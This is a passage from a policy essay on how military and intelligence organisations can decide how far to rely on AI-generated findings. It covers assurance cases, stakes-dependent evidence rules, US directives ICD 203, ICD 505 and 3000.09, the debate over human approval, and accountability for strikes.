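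The other two verdicts give less reason for optimism. "No violation" gives the reader nothing to inspect, and it might make a finding feel complete, as an explanation might. People might come to ignore "unknown" as they ignore general warnings, or they might treat it as proof that the finding is false. Nobody can tell from the monitor's design how people will respond to either verdict.

Researchers could test how a monitor's verdicts affect analysts' reliance on AI by giving analysts the same findings with and without the verdicts. The test should include some findings that the monitor clears without issuing an alert, and it should compare relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The participants would need to be serving analysts. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and in seven the AI was simulated.

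## How can an organisation turn the evidence into rules for action?

Staff can study audits and the designs of monitors weeks before a report arrives and decide which findings will justify which actions. An officer who has one minute to respond, too little time to study that evidence, then only has to check whether the report meets the conditions the staff set.

The organisation also has to gather much of the evidence before the report arrives. A cell of 20 people needs more than a week to check 300 findings, so an audit that starts when a launcher appears will finish too late. People who set a standard during an attack also have more reason to lower it than they had a month earlier. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, attributes civilian harm to tools that people trusted beyond their tested reliability, and calls for clear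 procedures on how staff may use AI in decisions.

Rules made in advance will not fit every case. A staff could let the officer on duty demand more evidence than the rules require, but accept less only with a written reason and a named superior's approval. This suits strikes better than warnings, because people can die when a warning is delayed.

### Building an assurance case

Engineers use an assurance case to justify relying on a system whose failure could do serious harm. They start with a top claim, such as "this railway signal is safe to use on this line", and argue for it by breaking it into smaller claims that each need evidence. They also list the doubts that, if justified, would defeat each step of the argument.

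Suppose a navy has software that searches satellite radar images for ships that are not broadcasting their positions. The staff want to be able to claim that "the feed may direct unarmed patrol aircraft to look at reported ships without human review". Here is a short case for that claim, with invented figures:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A wasted flight does little harm | Missing a ship is four times as bad as wasting a flight, so a report needs only a 20% chance of being right | The flight could take the aircraft within range of enemy missiles |
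| Reports are right often enough | In a random audit, 135 of 150 reports were right in calm seas and 105 of 150 in rough seas | An enemy has started to put out decoys |
| The feed finds most ships | It found 285 of 300 ships that were broadcasting their positions | Ships that hide may be smaller and harder to detect |
| The software has not changed since the audit | Each report carries a version number | The developer changed the software but not the number |
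| The staff would notice a failure | A monitor checks for missing data and impossible speeds, and catches the invented ships that staff insert | An enemy sends in false tracks that break no rule |

The 20 per cent comes from the threshold formula. In rough seas, three in ten of the feed's reports were wrong, but it still passes easily because the 95 per cent interval for the share of correct reports runs from about 62 to 77 per cent, well above 20 per cent.

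The staff can respond to a doubt by collecting more evidence, accepting the risk or narrowing the claim. They could require a person to approve any flight within range of the missiles. They cannot easily count the hidden ships that the feed misses, but they could keep sending some aircraft along randomly chosen routes to find some of them and help estimate the total. Every flight checks a report, so to guard against decoys the staff could suspend the feed if more than half of the last 40 flights found nothing. At the audited error rates, that would seldom happen by chance.

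The claim would then be that the present version of the feed may direct unarmed aircraft outside missile range without human review, until the software changes or too many flights find nothing. This is narrower than what the staff wanted, but it is close to a usable rule.

A conclusion that depends on several steps is less certain than any one of them. If staff are 95 per cent sure of each of five steps, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25 per cent. A navy might accept that risk for patrol flights but not for strikes.

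The example is also easy because an aircrew can go and look. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's laboratory, distinguishes puzzles, which have answers that people can check, from mysteries, which depend on things like human behaviour. A ship's position is a puzzle, but whether a brigade is preparing to attack is closer to a mystery. A staff that tried to write an assurance case for findings of the second kind would have little evidence to cite.

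If people are part of the process, the case needs evidence about them too. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how the models behave in hurried, high-pressure and hierarchical settings, or how people under stress respond to them. That evidence is hard to get. Dstl's researchers found few military staff free to take part in controlled tests, and rarely knew what would have happened if people had decided differently.

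The people who write an assurance case usually want to use the system, so they are poor judges of doubts about it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. An organisation should therefore assign somebody who gains nothing from approval to look for flaws in the case.

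### Rules that depend on the stakes

An organisation with many systems and many kinds of action needs a standard set of rules. The table below is only an illustration that uses figures from the launcher example, and no armed force is known to use it.

| Action | Audit record | Monitor verdict | Independent sources | If the verdict is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | None | Any, stored with the finding | None | Log it, marked "unknown" |
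| Send a sensor | More than 5% of reports right, even at the low end of the interval | No violation that casts doubt on the location | None | Send one if it is free and the flight is safe |
| Alert a commander | More than half right, even at the low end | No violation | One, or a statement that there is none | Alert at once if waiting could cost lives, marked "unconfirmed"; otherwise wait |
| Use force | At most 3 wrong in 300 random checks of confirmed targets in similar terrain | No violation, with complete and current evidence | Two of different kinds, plus a current source on who uses the site | Do not strike until the evidence is restored |

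Under these rules, the original launcher alert, which is right 8.7 per cent of the time, justifies sending a drone but not alerting a commander. Even justifying the drone takes a fairly large audit. If 9 of 100 checked alerts were right, the interval would start at about 4 per cent, which is too low. If 26 of 300 were right, it would start at nearly 6 per cent, which is high enough.

The audit for the use of force covers confirmed targets, meaning findings that have already met the other conditions in that row, because raw alerts would never pass. The row also requires a separate source on who uses the site, because two sensors can give matching readings of a building without showing that it has become a school, as the one in Minab had.

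If an army refuses to strike when the verdict is "unknown", an enemy who can jam a radio link could protect its launchers by making every verdict "unknown". But allowing those strikes would let the same enemy use jamming to hide evidence that a target was false. An army that refuses to strike on an "unknown" should expect jamming and buy some sensors that are hard to jam.

Missile defence does not fit the table, because a crew with a minute to decide cannot wait for a lost link to come back. A battery would need its own assurance case that covers friendly aircraft with broken transponders. The battery might also need different rules for a heavy missile attack and for a quiet day, when nearly everything on the radar is friendly.

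The staff should also classify an action by what usually follows it. If a commander orders a strike after 95 of every 100 alerts, an alert is close to being a decision to strike and needs nearly the same evidence. Otherwise, people in a hurry could avoid the strictest rules by calling everything an alert.

### The American rules on intelligence analysis

The official American rules are less specific than this. McMahon (2024) traces the rules on analysis to a law passed after the attacks of September 2001, which required intelligence to be timely, objective and based on all available sources. They are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

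ICD 203 requires analysts to identify their sources and describe what affects the sources' quality, including age, completeness and possible deception. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, state any assumption that a conclusion depends on, and explain what would follow if that assumption were wrong. They must also consider other explanations. Each agency must regularly review its products against these standards.

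The directive gives a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. For example, "very unlikely" means a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which is how good they think the basis for a judgement is, and may not put both in the same sentence. This would rule out a phrase such as "very likely, with high confidence".

The vocabulary works less well for choosing actions. An analyst would have to call the 8.7 per cent alert "very unlikely" to be a launcher, and a reader might then ignore it even though it justifies a drone flight. The scale also stops at 99 per cent, but in the launcher example an officer with a perfect drone needed a 99.75 per cent probability that the target was a launcher to strike without flying the drone first. Commanders who apply thresholds need the number as well as the word.

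ICD 203 does not mention AI, and ODNI's list of directives and their supplements, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no AI supplement to it. The list does include a standard for citing open-source and commercial information, which, according to Federal News Network, also covers services that use AI.

The main rules on AI are in a separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025). It requires agencies to design their AI, "when relevant", so that staff can follow ICD 203 and the rules on sourcing. Data must be traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Agencies must audit their AI periodically and keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance. Unless security or operational reasons prevent it, they must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, as NGA does with its label.

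ICD 505 makes staff responsible for conclusions they draw with AI and requires that they be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings "when appropriate". It does not set a minimum time for this review or require agencies to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

The minimum risk practices in ICD 505 now have an uncertain basis. The directive requires agencies to follow at least the risk practices in a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-25, and its companion framework. On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) and ordered a new policy within 90 days. ICD 505's duties to audit, trace and label do not depend on the rescinded memorandum.

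### The rules on weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must go through realistic testing, and the relevant staff must be able to audit their data sources. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its operators intended must stop or request further instructions, which resembles the rule for "unknown" in the table. The directive does not set an acceptable error rate.

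The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The 2023 version added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the CIA and asked the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about the reviews, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well they work.

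NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Yearly reviews are more frequent than before, but still slow compared with the days it can take troops to replace a model.

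These rules can fail to cover a report that a person uses to order a strike. ICD 203 and ICD 505 bind the intelligence agencies, but not a combatant command that receives their reports. Directive 3000.09 concerns weapon systems and probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. The laws of war and other targeting rules still apply, but they don't specifically address how far to rely on software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents, including those that begin with a targeting recommendation.

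The broadest international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It asks states to ensure that their own defence staff can audit the methods and data behind military AI, and to test each system for clearly defined uses throughout its life. It also asks them to train the people who use or approve AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding, sets no error rates and provides for no inspections.

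### Thirty days to adopt a model

Policy has also shortened the time to build assurance cases. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release and lets a board waive testing requirements that are not set by law.

Thirty days is enough for some audits. In that time, twenty analysts working every day could make 1,200 four-hour checks, or 300 in each of four kinds of terrain. That might be enough to audit a launcher detector if somebody had already collected the ground truth. The same number of checks would not cover a general-purpose language model, which staff may use for hundreds of different tasks.

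NSPM-11 orders the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to produce an assurance strategy and standard test methods within 120 days. Kane and Chaudhry therefore go a little too far when they also criticise the memorandum for making assurance a goal without naming the office responsible. But the memorandum does not name anyone who must certify that a particular system is good enough for a particular use.

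### The dispute over human approval

Mysyshyn criticised reliance on an approval button at a hearing on 16 September 2026 of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned human approval may not ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. The Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, none of them a serving commander or Pentagon official.

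Besides the shortage of time, Just Security points to automation bias and the loss of skills among people who no longer do the analysis themselves. It cites reports that Israeli operators often treated the recommendations of Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, as if they were human decisions. Human Rights Watch, which was represented at the hearing, wants more than better review. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

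Commanders reply that people still decide and that AI helps them decide in time. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* quotes a video statement in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Joseph Votel, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, told Task & Purpose that AI should help select targets because it can examine data much faster than people. In the same article, the retired Air Force general David Deptula drew the line between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it.

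The case for speed is strong when a delay could get people killed, as when an aircrew needs a warning or a launcher is about to fire. It is weaker for targets chosen long in advance, because staff had time to check them. This probably includes most targets in the Iran campaign. A moratorium on AI would avoid the errors it introduces, but would also remove a tool that can find civilians as well as targets.

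Officials sometimes overstate what the current rules require. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and it allows such weapons under certain conditions.

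### What a signature is worth

An approval is useful evidence only if the reviewer is less likely to approve a wrong finding than a right one. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 findings, 50 of which are wrong. The first sees the images, their dates and the monitor's verdicts, and rejects 80 per cent of the wrong findings and 2 per cent of the right ones. The second sees only a label and coordinates, and rejects 2 per cent of each.

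| | Wrong findings approved | Right findings approved | Share of approved findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 10 | 931 | 1.1% |
| Second officer | 49 | 931 | 5.0% |

The second officer's signature does not reduce the share of findings that are wrong, which was 5 per cent before the review. Yet both officers leave the same kind of record, a name and a time beside each target.

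An organisation can plant errors in reports to test whether reviewers catch them, since a high approval rate alone does not show this. If reviewers approve false reports as readily as true ones, the organisation should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It should then either give them better information and more time or require other evidence.

The signature may still make someone answerable. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. NSPM-11 likewise keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable. That rules out blaming the machine but leaves open how to divide responsibility among people. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask whether programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors are criminally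 responsible when AI leads people to make a targeting mistake.

Often, nobody may be criminally responsible for acting on a false report. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who honestly relied on the report has usually not committed one. The same is true when the error was a human analyst's honest mistake, so software did not create this gap in responsibility. But software can repeat an error across thousands of reports, and the people who know its error rate may be far from the officer who signs.

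It seems fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have found out or changed. The signer could have noticed that an image was out of date or that a verdict was "unknown". The official who accepted the assurance case could have noticed that nobody had tested the software in woodland, and the commander who set the pace knew how many minutes each reviewer would have. Someone who knew that an audit had failed and ordered people to use the system anyway would be much more to blame than the officer who pressed the button.

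Dividing responsibility this way could let each person blame another, so the commander should remain answerable for the whole arrangement. Investigators also need to be able to reconstruct what happened. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* says the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that led to civilian deaths, and replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If so, nobody can tell whether the software was wrong, whether a reviewer could have caught the error, or who had accepted the risk. To hold people responsible, an organisation has to store the finding, the software version, the monitor's verdict and the approvers' names with the record of each strike.
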